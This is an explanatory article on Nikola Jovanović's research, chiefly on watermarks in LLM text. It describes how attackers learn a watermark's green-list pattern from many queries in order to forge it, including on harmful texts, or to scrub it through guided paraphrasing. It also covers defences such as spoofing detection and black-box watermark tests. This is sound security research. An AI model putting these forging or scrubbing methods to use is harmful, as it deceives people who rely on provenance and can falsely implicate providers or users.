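# Nikola Jovanović on the robustness and limits of LLM watermarking

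## Nikola Jovanović's research and how a text watermark works

Nikola Jovanović is a machine learning researcher who studies watermarks for AI-generated text and images. Such a watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a provider places in its model's output so that a detector can later attribute the content to that model. Jovanović's best-known work, *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024), showed that an outsider could both forge and remove the leading text watermarks of the time.

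When that paper appeared, its authors knew of no company that had deployed a text watermark. By the autumn of 2026, Google had built a watermarking method called SynthID-Text into its Gemini models and Anthropic had announced plans to adopt it, as Fan Xiaoli (2026) reported in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (roughly, "AI writing now carries a secret mark"). That October, OpenAI introduced its own text watermark in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), which described the technology as early, with significant limitations.

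Jovanović was affiliated with Union University in Belgrade and later with ETH Zurich, according to the dblp bibliography page *Nikola Jovanovic 0001*. At ETH Jovanović did doctoral work in the SRI Lab, led by the computer scientist Martin Vechev, who co-authored every paper that dblp lists for Jovanović from 2022 to the spring of 2025. A second database entry, *Nikola Jovanovic*, lists at least 29 papers between 2018 and 2025, but counts some twice, as preprint and as publication. In May 2026 Jovanović's profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Nikola Jovanović*, still linked to the lab's page and listed trustworthy AI and watermarking as interests. Some of the later work involved researchers outside Zurich, including a 2025 paper on generated images that has Jovanović as first author and appears on the CV of Pierre Fernandez, a watermarking researcher at Meta.

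### Guarantees for neural networks

Jovanović's watermarking papers all date from 2024 or later. Earlier work was mainly on guarantees, which are statements about a neural network's behaviour that are backed by a proof or a statistical bound and so apply beyond the examples tested.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022), by Jovanović, Mislav Balunović, Maximilian Baader and Vechev, concerns a puzzle about image classifiers. A change to an image too small for a person to see can make a classifier give the wrong label. A certified defence trains the network so that researchers can prove that no change up to a stated size has this effect. An exact proof takes too much computation for all but small networks, so researchers use a relaxation, a simpler calculation whose bounds contain every output the network could produce. The simplest relaxation tracks only an interval for each unit of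 the network, from its lowest value to its highest. Intervals are loose because they ignore how quantities depend on one another. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, though the answer is always 0. Tighter relaxations track some of these dependencies.

Researchers had repeatedly found that training with plain intervals often produced networks with more provable robustness than training with tighter bounds. This was a paradox, because such training minimises the worst error that the bounds allow, so tighter bounds should produce better networks. Jovanović and co-authors traced it to two properties of a relaxation besides tightness, which they called continuity and sensitivity. Some tight relaxations lack continuity because they switch between two ways of bounding a unit, so a minute change in the network's weights makes the bound jump. Training proceeds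 by small steps along a slope, and there is no slope to follow at a jump. Sensitivity is how intricately the bounds depend on the weights. When that dependence is strong and irregular, the slope at one point is a poor guide to the effect of the next step. Experiments comparing several popular relaxations fitted this account. Attempts to improve one property usually worsened another, so the paper explained the paradox but did not find a way around it.

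*Private and Reliable Neural Network Inference* (2022), written with Marc Fischer, Samuel Steffen and Vechev, combines two protections that researchers had mostly studied separately. A hospital may want a company's model to classify a scan without the company seeing it. Fully homomorphic encryption lets the company compute on the encrypted scan and return an encrypted answer that only the hospital can read. The hospital may also want assurance that a slight disturbance in the scan would not change the answer. Randomized smoothing provides this by adding random noise to many copies of the scan, classifying each copy, and applying a statistical test to the votes. If one answer wins clearly enough, then with high probability it is also the answer for every input within a certain distance of the scan.

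Homomorphic encryption handles addition and multiplication well, but a program cannot branch on which encrypted score is largest. Smoothing requires picking the largest score and counting votes, so Jovanović and co-authors built substitutes for these operations from arithmetic that the encryption permits. They combined the substitutes into a system called Phoenix, which was the first to offer private inference together with guarantees of robustness and fairness, and ran without prohibitive delays.

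The third project concerns data that one organisation prepares and others use. In fair representation learning, the data's owner passes each record through an encoder, a program that transforms it so as to hide a sensitive attribute such as sex while keeping what is useful for prediction. Earlier methods could show that the classifiers their designers tried on the transformed data were fair. Someone else might still train a classifier that was not. *FARE* (2023), by Jovanović, Balunović, Dimitar Dimitrov and Vechev, closes this gap by restricting the encoder to a limited number of possible outputs, in practice the end points of a decision tree. Every person's record ends up in one of k cells, and a later classifier can do nothing except decide how to treat each cell. If pᵢ is the share of one group that falls in cell i and qᵢ the share of the other group, the largest gap in acceptance rates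 that any classifier can produce is

½ · (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|).

Suppose there are three cells, and one group splits 50, 30 and 20 per cent across them while the other splits 40, 30 and 30. The formula gives 10 percentage points, and no classifier can be more unfair than that, however it is trained. The true shares are unknown, so FARE estimates them from a sample and adds a margin to get an upper bound that holds with high confidence for people from the same population. In the experiments, these bounds were often close to the unfairness measured for earlier methods, which offered no guarantee.

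A certificate of this sort limits harm but doesn't measure usefulness. An encoder that put everybody in a single cell would get a perfect score, even though its output would be useless. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024), which Angéline Pouget led with Jovanović as second author, made a related criticism of the whole field. Researchers judged methods mostly on the one prediction task they had used in training, although a shared representation is meant to serve tasks that nobody has thought of yet. This rewarded methods for discarding any information that task didn't need, in extreme cases until the representation had collapsed to a single yes-or-no value. Pouget and co-authors built a benchmark, TransFair, around tasks that were not used to train the encoder, and found that leading methods often did poorly on some of them.

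This early work also included attacks. LAMP (2022), by Balunović, Dimitrov, Jovanović and Vechev, recovered private text from federated learning, in which participants share model updates instead of their data to keep the data private.

### MathArena and the 2025 Olympiad

Jovanović also helped test language models on mathematics, in work led by others. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), on which he is fourth of five authors, tests models on new competitions as they come out, because older questions are all over the internet and a model may have memorised them. The website opened in February 2025, according to Mislav Balunović, and by the time of the conference version the team had run more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. Most such problems ask only for a final number, so for *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov and seven co-authors, including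 Jovanović, gave models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs, within hours of their release. Experienced graders marked each proof out of seven points. In these tests, from the spring of 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25 per cent of the points and every other model less than 5 per cent. That July, systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, without tools or internet access, as Simon Willison noted. By the end of 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

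### The red-green watermark

Most of the watermarking research described below concerns the red-green watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and uses these to draw the next token at random. The watermark changes the scores just before the model draws the token.

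The provider first picks a secret number, called the key. At each step, the software turns the preceding tokens into a number and combines it with the key to start a pseudorandom generator, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same starting number. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list for that step, which contains a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a "red" list, which contains the rest. The number of preceding tokens used is called the context size, h. In the original version h is 1, so the green list after "very" is always the same, and it differs from the one after "quite".

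The software then boosts the green tokens by adding a constant, δ, to their scores. With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. If a green word and a red word were the only options and equally likely, the green word now has an 88 per cent chance. If the red word had a 99 per cent chance, its chance falls only to 93 per cent. The text stays readable because the boost has most effect where several words would do and little where only one will. A passage with few free choices, such as a formula or a quotation, therefore carries a weak signal. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also described a stricter version that forbids red tokens altogether, but it harms the text too much to be practical.

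To check a text, the provider needs the key and does not need the model. The detector goes through the text token by token, rebuilds the green list for each position from the key and the preceding tokens, and counts how many tokens are green. Someone writing without the key picks green tokens only by luck, at a rate of about γ. The detector then computes the z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the count lies above what unwatermarked text would give:

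z = (green count − γL) / √(Lγ(1−γ)),

where L is the text's length in tokens. Take a text of 200 tokens and a green share of 0.25. Chance alone would make 50 tokens green, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A text with 90 green tokens has z ≈ 6.5, and unwatermarked text would get that far less than once in a billion tries. A text with 55 has z ≈ 0.8, which happens by luck in roughly one text out of five and is evidence of nothing.

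The provider chooses the detection threshold, which sets the false positive rate, the share of unwatermarked texts that the detector will flag. A rate of 1 per cent puts the threshold at z ≈ 2.3, or 65 green tokens in this example, and a rate of one in a thousand puts it at z ≈ 3.1, or 69. For a given proportion of green tokens, z grows with the square root of L. The text with 90 green tokens is 45 per cent green. A 50-token extract with the same proportion has a z-score of about 3.3, which is above the looser threshold but only just above the stricter one.

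These calculations treat each token's colour as an independent draw. Repeated phrases break that assumption, because the same word after the same context always has the same colour. Some detectors therefore count each repeated sequence only once.

The newer commercial schemes also use a key and the context, but they steer the choice of word differently. A constant boost to green words changes the model's word probabilities even when averaged over all keys. If a model has only two words to choose from, at 90 and 10 per cent, and one of them is green, then with δ = 2 the likelier word has a 98 or 99 per cent chance when it is green and 55 per cent when it is red, an average of about 77. Li Xiang, first author of the paper on OpenAI's method, textGrain, illustrated the alternative for Fan with the sentence "the weather today is very …", which a model is equally likely to continue with "warm"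 or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise "warm" to 70 per cent and the other half lower it to 30, so the average over all keys is still 50. A provider uses one particular key, so a detector can look for the tilt that key produces. OpenAI's method also limits how much of the model's freedom of choice the watermark may use up.

### Spoofing, scrubbing and the supposed trade-off

Two kinds of attack threaten any such scheme. Spoofing means producing text that the detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model. Jovanović and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could hurt a provider by publishing harmful texts at scale that appear to come from its model. Some watermarks also encode which customer made a request, so a forgery could incriminate a particular person. Scrubbing means rewriting watermarked text so that the detector no longer finds the watermark. The rewritten text must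 keep its meaning to be useful to the attacker, who might be a student hiding the use of a chatbot or someone flooding a shop with fake reviews.

Researchers in early 2024 thought that changing the context size would reduce one of these two dangers but increase the other. A smaller context seemed to make spoofing easier. For example, Unigram, a scheme Zhao and colleagues published that year, has h = 0, which means it ignores the preceding tokens and uses a single green list everywhere. An attacker who collects enough of the model's answers could notice which words appear unusually often and use them. With h = 1, there is a separate list for each preceding token. With h = 3 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible contexts, and an attacker could observe only a tiny fraction of them.

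Longer contexts make the watermark less robust to editing. Replacing one token changes the colour test for that token and for the h tokens after it, because their green lists depended on it. Suppose an attacker swaps three tokens in ten at random, one for one and without knowing any colours. Under Unigram, 70 per cent of the tests are unaffected. When h is 3, a test is unaffected only if its token and the three before it are all kept, which happens 24 per cent of the time. The z-score of the text that began at 6.5 would fall to about 4.6 under Unigram, still well above any usual threshold, and to about 1.6 when h is 3.

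Kirchenbauer and colleagues identified this trade-off in a second paper in 2024, and later work repeated it. They also proposed a variant that partly escapes it, which Jovanović and colleagues call KGW2-SelfHash. It uses three preceding tokens plus the candidate token itself, converts each of the four into a number, and keeps only the smallest. The starting number for the generator is

min{H(Tₜ₋₃), H(Tₜ₋₂), H(Tₜ₋₁), H(Tₜ)} · ξ · H(Tₜ),

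where Tₜ is the candidate token, H the function that converts a token into a number, and ξ the secret key. Swapping one of the earlier words now alters the result only if that word had the smallest number or its replacement does, so many edits leave the colour of the tokens after them untouched. The cost falls on the provider, whose software has to work out a fresh split for each candidate word before it knows whether that word is green.

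After extensive testing, Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended this variant as the best compromise between text quality and robustness. Their tests suggested that its signal would survive paraphrasing if the text was long enough, and others considered it safe from spoofing. Zhao and colleagues had supposed that the danger of spoofing was insignificant for Unigram, at the other end of the scale. Jovanović and colleagues set out to break these schemes and disprove the assumptions about them.

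## Forging and removing watermarks, and how forgeries can be found

In early 2024 Jovanović and colleagues argued that text watermarks were not ready for use. They said researchers had greatly overestimated how well watermarks would withstand a determined opponent, who could learn much of the secret pattern just by asking the model questions. They called this watermark stealing. Some researchers at the time thought the best schemes were nearly ready, and both the tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues and a benchmark of existing schemes by Julien Piet and colleagues had been encouraging. OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet had pledged to use watermarks, and the European Union's coming AI Act provided for them.

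### How the pattern leaks

A red-green watermark makes green tokens more frequent, and anyone who collects enough of the model's answers can measure the excess. Suppose "cold" follows "very" 2 per cent of the time in ordinary text and 5 per cent of the time in the model's answers. The most likely reason is that "cold" is green after "very". The model might also use the phrase that often without a watermark, so some of these guesses will be wrong, but a forgery can succeed despite some mistakes. In the earlier example of a 200-token text, 19 more green tokens than expected by chance are enough to pass a threshold of one false alarm in a thousand.

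To measure an excess, the attacker needs to know what unwatermarked answers would look like. Jovanović and colleagues assumed that the provider offers none, so they asked a different, freely available model the same questions and used its answers as the baseline. This worked about as well as using unwatermarked answers from the provider's model.

Longer contexts make the task harder, because most sequences of three tokens appear too rarely in the attacker's collection to support a guess, if they appear at all. SelfHash, the leading scheme, keeps only the smallest of the tokens' numbers, which helps it survive editing but also makes its pattern easier to learn. A word with a very small number determines the colours whenever it is among the three preceding tokens, whatever the other two are, so an attacker can learn from every passage where this happens. When Jovanović and colleagues left this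 shortcut out of their method, their forgery success rate fell from around 80 per cent to below 50.

The attacker ends up with a score for each possible next token that estimates how likely the token is to be green. To forge the watermark, the attacker has another model write a text and nudges it towards tokens with high scores. To remove the watermark, the attacker has a paraphrasing model rewrite the text and nudges it away from those tokens. Earlier researchers had discussed learning the pattern only as a way to forge the watermark. The supposed trade-off between vulnerability to forgery and vulnerability to removal no longer holds once the attacker has the scores, because the same scores help with both.

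### What the attack achieved

The team tested this on watermarked versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They sent 30,000 queries, which would have cost about $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, and found that about 10,000 gave similar results. The attacker learned from news-like text, had no access to the detector, and then had to produce other kinds of writing, such as stories and book reports. A forgery counted as a success only if a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 flagged it and GPT-4 gave it at least 6.5 out of 10 for style, consistency and accuracy.

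With Mistral 7B as the forger's own model, 80 to 86 per cent of attempts to forge the SelfHash watermark succeeded for creative writing and book reports. Three other small models had success rates between 55 and 95 per cent. One forgery, a letter asking the city of Berkeley for a refund because a basketball camp had been boring, had a z-score of 9.7. Even at a false positive rate of one in a million, 64 to 79 per cent of the forgeries made with Mistral passed as watermarked.

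The attack worked equally well for harmful texts. The larger Llama model refused every harmful question in the test set, while Mistral refused 4 per cent. The attacker still learned enough from the Llama model's harmless answers to forge its watermark on texts it would have refused to write, and 87 per cent of those forgeries succeeded. A provider that relies on the watermark as proof of authorship would have to take responsibility for these texts.

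The team tested scrubbing on texts averaging more than 1,000 tokens, because an ordinary paraphraser can already remove most watermarks from short ones. DIPPER, a widely used paraphrasing model, removed the SelfHash watermark in at most 3 per cent of cases on its own. With the stolen scores, it succeeded in 76 to 90 per cent of cases in the main tests, and in about 86 per cent on average when two further sets of prompts are included. Five rounds of paraphrasing without the scores succeeded in 12 to 32 per cent. One story started with a z-score of 29.9. DIPPER alone lowered it to 6.9, which is still unmistakably watermarked, and DIPPER with the stolen scores lowered it to 0.8, which is ordinary for human writing.

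The attack did less well on a variant called Sum, which adds up the numbers of all three preceding tokens, so that the attacker cannot rely on just one of them. On writing prompts, forgery succeeded in 54 per cent of cases against the smaller Llama model and 77 per cent against the larger. But DIPPER alone removed this watermark in 71 to 92 per cent of cases. At the other extreme is Unigram, which ignores context. DIPPER removed it in 1 to 11 per cent of cases alone, and in 66 to 94 per cent with the scores. Part of the old trade-off survives, since a longer context did make forgery harder, but the experiments refuted the idea that a watermark which is easy to forge will at least be hard to remove.

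### Possible remedies and the limits of the tests

Jovanović and colleagues tested whether a provider could prevent forgery by rotating keys. In their simulation, the provider picked one of a small set of keys at random for each answer, and the attacker had the same 30,000 answers as before. With three keys, forgery succeeded in 81 per cent of cases on writing prompts and 78 per cent on harmful ones. With four, the rates were 68 and 73 per cent. Using many more keys has drawbacks. If a provider switches between two keys at every token, the detector has to count a token as green if it is green under either key. This raises the green share of ordinary text from 25 to 44 per cent (1 − 0.75²), which is higher than the share the team saw in watermarked text. Switching keys between answers can also make scrubbing easier, because the patterns cancel out over many answers and expose the model's unwatermarked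 preferences.

They saw more promise in watermarks that leave the model's word probabilities unchanged on average over all possible keys, since their attack works by detecting changes in those probabilities. But they warned that a real provider uses only one key, or a few, so some change remains detectable. Later work confirmed this. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) described how to estimate such a scheme's key from a few samples and forge its watermark. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reported strong forgeries across six schemes of both types after training on only 100 pairs of human texts and watermarked paraphrases.

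The original experiments had several limits. The models were small, even by 2024 standards, and all the schemes were of the red-green type. The attacker knew everything about the scheme except the key, which is a standard assumption in security research but generous to the attacker. The watermark also used a strong boost of δ = 4, which multiplies the odds of a green token by about 55, while many other studies use δ = 2. A stronger watermark is easier to detect, but also easier for an attacker to learn.

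### Replications and replies

Shen, Huang and Wan published the first detailed reply, *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025), which accepted that the stealing attack works and tried to design a watermark that resists it. They repeated the attack and forged a SelfHash-type watermark in 85 to 95 per cent of cases at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. When they lengthened the window from four tokens, counting the candidate itself, to six, the success rate fell to between 10 and 31 per cent. The watermark also became easier to remove by paraphrasing, as the old trade-off predicts.

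Their own scheme, SEEK, keeps the long window but tolerates edits better. It assigns every token one of six numbers and divides the vocabulary into six parts, one for each number. Each part has two possible divisions into green and red, and the choice between them depends on whether the part's number occurs among those of the six preceding tokens. If a paraphraser replaces a word, most parts keep their colours, and even the part with that word's number keeps them if another nearby word has the same number. The stealing attack succeeded against SEEK in 7 to 18 per cent of cases. After ChatGPT had paraphrased the texts, a detector with a 1 per cent false positive rate still found SEEK's watermark in 69 to 86 per cent of them, compared with 59 to 74 per cent for the SelfHash-type scheme.

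This is good evidence that watermark designers can resist the known attack, whether it is used to forge watermarks or to remove them, but weaker evidence about future attacks. With six parts and two divisions of each, SEEK has at most 64 green lists, far fewer than the number of possible contexts. Shen and colleagues tested it against two existing forgery methods, and an attack that exploits the small number of lists might do better.

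The attack did much worse in *MarkSec*, an independent comparison from Zhejiang University (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *MarkSec* tested it against four versions of the red-green watermark on Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. The detector accepted no more than 1 per cent of the forgeries, and none of those it accepted was of acceptable quality. It accepted 98 to 100 per cent of the forgeries made by De-Mark, a rival method that requires more access to the model, but only 47 to 64 per cent were both accepted and good enough as text. In the scrubbing tests, the stealing attack removed the watermark in 75 to 88 per cent of cases, but it often damaged the text. When Li and colleagues counted only rewrites that an automatic judge found acceptable, its success rate was 41 to 53 per cent, compared with 59 to 80 per cent for plain DIPPER.

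These results don't straightforwardly contradict the original ones. Li and colleagues described their forgery test as a small feasibility check. They also used a boost of 2, half the original strength, and DIPPER's high success rate shows that their watermarks were easy to remove without any stolen knowledge. In the original tests, DIPPER alone almost never succeeded against SelfHash. Together, the studies suggest that strengthening a watermark helps it withstand ordinary paraphrasing but gives a forger more to learn from. Shen and colleagues similarly found that a scheme with a one-token context was harder to forge than one with a three-token context. They thought the second scheme's texts were easier to learn from because they carried a stronger signal.

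Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) tested learned forgeries on the probability-preserving type of watermark that companies now deploy. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, they found that attacks which learn from collected answers could forge most texts when the context was two tokens long, but at most 3 per cent when it was three. The original attack achieved 54 to 77 per cent on Sum, which also has a three-token context but uses a strong boost. A context of three tokens therefore looks like a real obstacle to this kind of forgery for providers today, though attackers are still improving their methods. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026), for instance, criticised the original attack for combining its clues with fixed weights and proposed an adaptive version.

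### Telling a forgery from the real thing

Jovanović also worked on a defence against forgery. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) showed that a provider can often recognise a forgery after the detector has accepted it. The method requires no change to the watermark, so it doesn't reduce text quality or robustness.

The detection method exploits gaps in a forger's knowledge. A forger learns from a limited collection of the model's answers, in which common sequences of words appear many times and rare ones hardly ever. In a forged text, the tokens that complete common sequences are therefore green unusually often, while those that complete rare sequences are green only by chance. The real watermarking software uses the key to determine every token's colour, so how common a sequence is makes no difference. A forged text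 and a genuine one may have the same number of green tokens, but in the forgery they are concentrated in the common sequences.

The test measures this as a correlation. For each token in the suspicious text, the provider records whether it is green and how common the surrounding sequence is. The provider does not have the forger's collection and uses a large body of ordinary web text in its place. If colour and frequency are unrelated, as they should be in a genuine text, the correlation S will be close to zero, and in a text of T tokens the quantity

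Z = √T · S

follows a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A correlation of 0.1 in a text of 500 tokens gives Z ≈ 2.2. Luck alone would put about one genuine text in 40 that far from zero, so this is not enough to call the text a forgery at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The same correlation in 3,000 tokens gives Z ≈ 5.5, which would happen by luck less than once in ten million texts.

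Colour and frequency can also be related in genuine text. After "the United States of", a model will write "America" whatever its colour, because a boost to other words cannot overcome so strong a preference. The last token of this very common sequence is therefore green only as often as it would be by chance. To allow for this, Gloaguen and colleagues take the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text and have the provider's model write a new, genuine continuation. They calculate the correlation for both texts and test the difference. This comparison is noisier, because both correlations come from limited samples. With two texts of equal length, a difference of 0.1 gives a test value of about 1.6 at 500 tokens and 3.9 at 3,000.

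Another version takes less computation because the model doesn't have to generate any text. It looks only at how common the earliest word of the context is, instead of the whole sequence. That word has so little influence on the model's next choice that the complication nearly disappears, but only when the context is three tokens long. With one or two tokens, the provider has to use the full comparison.

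The researchers tried the test on forgeries made by the stealing attack and by distillation, in which the forger trains a model on watermarked text until it tends to choose green tokens. They kept only the forgeries that the watermark detector had accepted. The table gives the share of these that the test caught at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, for texts of different lengths.

| Method of forgery | Context size | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
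|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Stealing | 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Stealing | 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Stealing (cheaper test) | 3 | 27% | 55% | 88% | 97% |
| Distillation | 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Distillation | 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The test caught more than 90 per cent of forgeries in every setting at 3,000 tokens, but only between 16 and 62 per cent at 500 tokens. The forgeries in the original stealing experiments averaged about 450 tokens, so a provider would miss many of them if it examined them one at a time. It can combine several texts into a longer one, as the researchers did to reach the greater lengths, but only if it knows that they come from the same source. The test is therefore better at exposing a campaign, such as hundreds of posts from one account, than at showing that a single letter was forged. A false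 positive would lead the provider to disown something that its model really wrote. People often edit a model's output before they use it, but the researchers found that such editing did not raise the false positive rate.

The test also worked on two watermarks outside the red-green family, and forgers can imitate both through distillation. But no theorem guarantees that the test will catch future forgeries. Gloaguen and colleagues suggested that a forger who learned the colours adaptively, for example by seeking out sequences that an ordinary collection of text lacks, might leave no such trace.

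Milis and colleagues proposed a different check, for providers that want to let anyone test a text for their watermark. The provider uses two keys, choosing one at random for each token, and publishes a detector for only one of them. Someone who forges a text by consulting the public detector strengthens only the public half of the signal, and the imbalance reveals the forgery. In their tests, even when the public detector gave a score for every token, the most successful forger got only 45 per cent of texts past both the full detector and the check for imbalance. When the detector returned only yes or no, forgery hardly ever succeeded. The check cannot catch the stealing attack, because the attacker learns from the model's answers, which contain both halves of the signal, and so reproduces both.

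"Piggyback" spoofing is a cruder forgery that requires no learning. The attacker takes a genuine answer and changes a few words, such as by inserting a name into an accusation or removing a "not". The text keeps its watermark because most of the tokens are still the model's own. The correlation test doesn't apply, because it looks for signs of a forger's incomplete knowledge of the watermark, and this attack doesn't use any such knowledge. The better a watermark survives editing, the easier this forgery becomes. In *DualGuard*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) addressed the attack with a watermark that adds two complementary signals according to the meaning of the text, and reported that the combination could both detect and trace such changes.

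## Testing a language model from outside: hidden watermarks, copied documents and reused models

Only a provider can use the test for forgeries, because it requires the key. Jovanović also worked on three tests for people who can only query a system. The first lets a user find out whether a model has a watermark. In the other two, an author watermarks documents or a developer watermarks a model, then looks for that watermark in the answers of a system someone else runs. A single answer provides very little evidence, so the tests pool hundreds or thousands of them.

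### Can users tell that a model has a watermark?

Some designers of probability-preserving watermarks had promised that users could not detect them, because there would be nothing to notice. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*. Detection matters because a forger has to know that a watermark is there before trying to learn it, and someone who wants to avoid watermarks could pick another model. The researchers assumed a tester who can only type prompts and read answers, and designed one test for each of three families of watermark.

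A red-green watermark makes a model's word choices depend on the preceding tokens. To detect this, the tester asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 7 7 7 7" with a random fruit from a list of four, and varies both the verb and the digit. The repeated digit fills the context that the watermark uses, while the verb lies outside it. A model without a watermark may prefer some fruits, but the digit should have little effect on its choice. A green list would make the model pick apples, for example, far more often after sevens than after fours, whichever verb comes first. The test collected 100 answers for each pairing of ten verbs and nine digits, or 9,000 in all, then shuffled the resulting table 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce such a consistent pattern.

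The second family, which the paper calls fixed-sampling, gives itself away by repetition. Here the key is a long list of random numbers, which replace the fresh random numbers that a model normally uses to draw its words. For each answer the software starts at a random position in the list and takes the numbers in order. The same prompt with the same starting position always produces the same answer, so a list with K positions allows at most K different answers to a prompt. The expected number of distinct answers after n queries is

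K · (1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ).

With 256 positions, the chance that 1,000 queries all miss a particular one is (255/256)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. The tester will therefore see about 251 distinct answers, where an ordinary model asked to continue "This is the story of" would give 1,000. A longer key doesn't hide the watermark. With 2,048 positions, more than the number of queries, the tester would still see only about 791 distinct answers.

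Watermarks in the third family keep a cache of the contexts that have already occurred. When a context comes up again, the software switches the watermark off, because repeating the same tilt would distort the model's choices. The tester asks the model to copy out a random string and then pick one of two fruits. After the first answer, the string is in the cache, so repeated queries show the model's natural preference. The tester then waits for the cache to clear, or uses several accounts, and asks again so that the watermark is active each time. Under one such scheme, a model that naturally picks each fruit half the time will now pick the same one every time. The test compares 75 answers with the watermark active to 75 without it.

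At OpenAI's GPT-4o prices, the three tests cost on average less than $3, $0.30 and $0.10 respectively. Gloaguen and colleagues ran them on seven open-weight models, and the tests were typically positive only when the model had a watermark from the family being tested for. However, on Alibaba's Qwen2 7B, the red-green test typically failed to reach significance for two of the eight versions of the watermark. On Llama 2 13B, the cache test detected one type of scheme in only 56 to 62 per cent of runs at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

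Gloaguen and colleagues also tried to hide the watermarks. Switching them off for every second answer made little difference to most of the tests. Ignoring the key for a random 5 per cent of tokens defeated the repetition test when the key had 2,048 positions, but not when it had 256. Other researchers had designed a watermark that is undetectable in theory but wasn't yet practical. Gloaguen's team used its main idea in a simpler scheme, which made the watermark harder to notice but also weaker.

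A tester who finds a watermark can then estimate its parameters. The answers already collected are enough to estimate the boost δ, and about 5,000 further queries reveal the context size of a basic red-green scheme. The watermark-stealing experiments assumed that the attacker knew such details, and that assumption now looks more realistic.

In 2024 the researchers applied all three tests to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no evidence of a watermark in any of them. This did not prove that the models had none, because the tests cover only three families of watermark and have not been proven to detect every scheme even within those. The result also doesn't apply to later models, such as those covered by OpenAI's 2026 watermark. A positive result is stronger evidence. However, running all three tests at a 5 per cent false positive rate gives up to about a 14 per cent chance of a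 false alarm if they are independent, so the tester should use a stricter threshold. Even a clear positive is evidence only about the model as a whole, and without the key the tester still can't tell whether a particular text carries the watermark.

### Probing SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind released SynthID-Text after the first version of this study. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, called it the first production-ready watermark for language models. SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament. The model proposes several candidates, the software gives them pseudorandom scores based on the key and the context, and higher-scoring candidates eliminate the others. The method is very different from a green list but has a similar effect, since the same tokens always have an advantage in a given context.

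The red-green test therefore worked on SynthID-Text too. On a copy of Google's open-weight Gemma 7B with SynthID-Text added, the median p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no watermark) over 100 runs was zero to three decimal places. But the tester has to get the context size exactly right. The run of digits also can't be too long, because the same context would then occur twice in the run and SynthID-Text's cache would switch the watermark off.

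In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, a 2024 post on the SRI Lab's website, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev reported no reliable evidence of the watermark in Gemini 1.5's API, the interface through which programs query the model. This agreed with Google's statement that it marked text only in the Gemini app and on the Gemini website. The app and website are poorly suited to sending thousands of near-identical prompts, so the team experimented on its own copies of the scheme. The positive results, which show that the scheme is detectable, all come from these copies rather than from Gemini itself.

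The post also tested SynthID-Text against watermark stealing. Against a basic red-green scheme with a context of four tokens, the attack succeeded 15 per cent of the time, far below its earlier results. Adding the tournament reduced the success rate to 9 per cent, and adding the cache reduced it to 4 per cent. Increasing the attacker's queries from 30,000 to 90,000 raised it to 15 per cent again, which suggests that forgery is possible but requires many queries. With a second type of detector, which Google trains on the model's own answers, the rate fell to 5 per cent. That detector partly recognises the model's style, and a forger normally writes with a different model. The forgeries also left the traces that the correlation test looks for.

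The SynthID-Text watermark was easy to remove. The paraphraser DIPPER, without any stolen knowledge, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on texts of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 2 and 26 per cent for two earlier schemes. With stolen knowledge, the rate was close to 100 per cent. Jovanović and colleagues attributed most of this weakness to the longer context, as the old trade-off would predict. They had not tuned the attack for SynthID-Text, so a determined attacker might do better.

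Gemini still used SynthID-Text in the autumn of 2026, but the information about the app and the API dates from December 2024. Anyone testing Gemini today should first check which services Google says it watermarks, because a negative result from an unmarked API would not show whether the app's text is watermarked.

### Finding copied documents with Ward

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to a question and passes both to the model. A publisher may suspect that such a collection includes its articles without permission, but the operator rarely reveals what the collection holds. *Ward* (2024), which Jovanović wrote as lead author with Staab and colleagues, proposed a way to find out.

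The owner must watermark the documents before publishing them, by having a language model with a red-green watermark rephrase each one. To check a suspect system later, the owner asks it one open question about each document. If the system retrieves the watermarked text, its answer will tend to reuse some of the wording, so a few more tokens than usual will be green. The owner joins all the answers, ignores repeated sequences, and computes a single z-score.

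Pooling makes a faint signal visible. Jovanović and colleagues required a z-score of at least 4, so with a green share γ and N tokens of answers, the proportion of green tokens has to reach

γ + 4 · √(γ(1−γ)/N).

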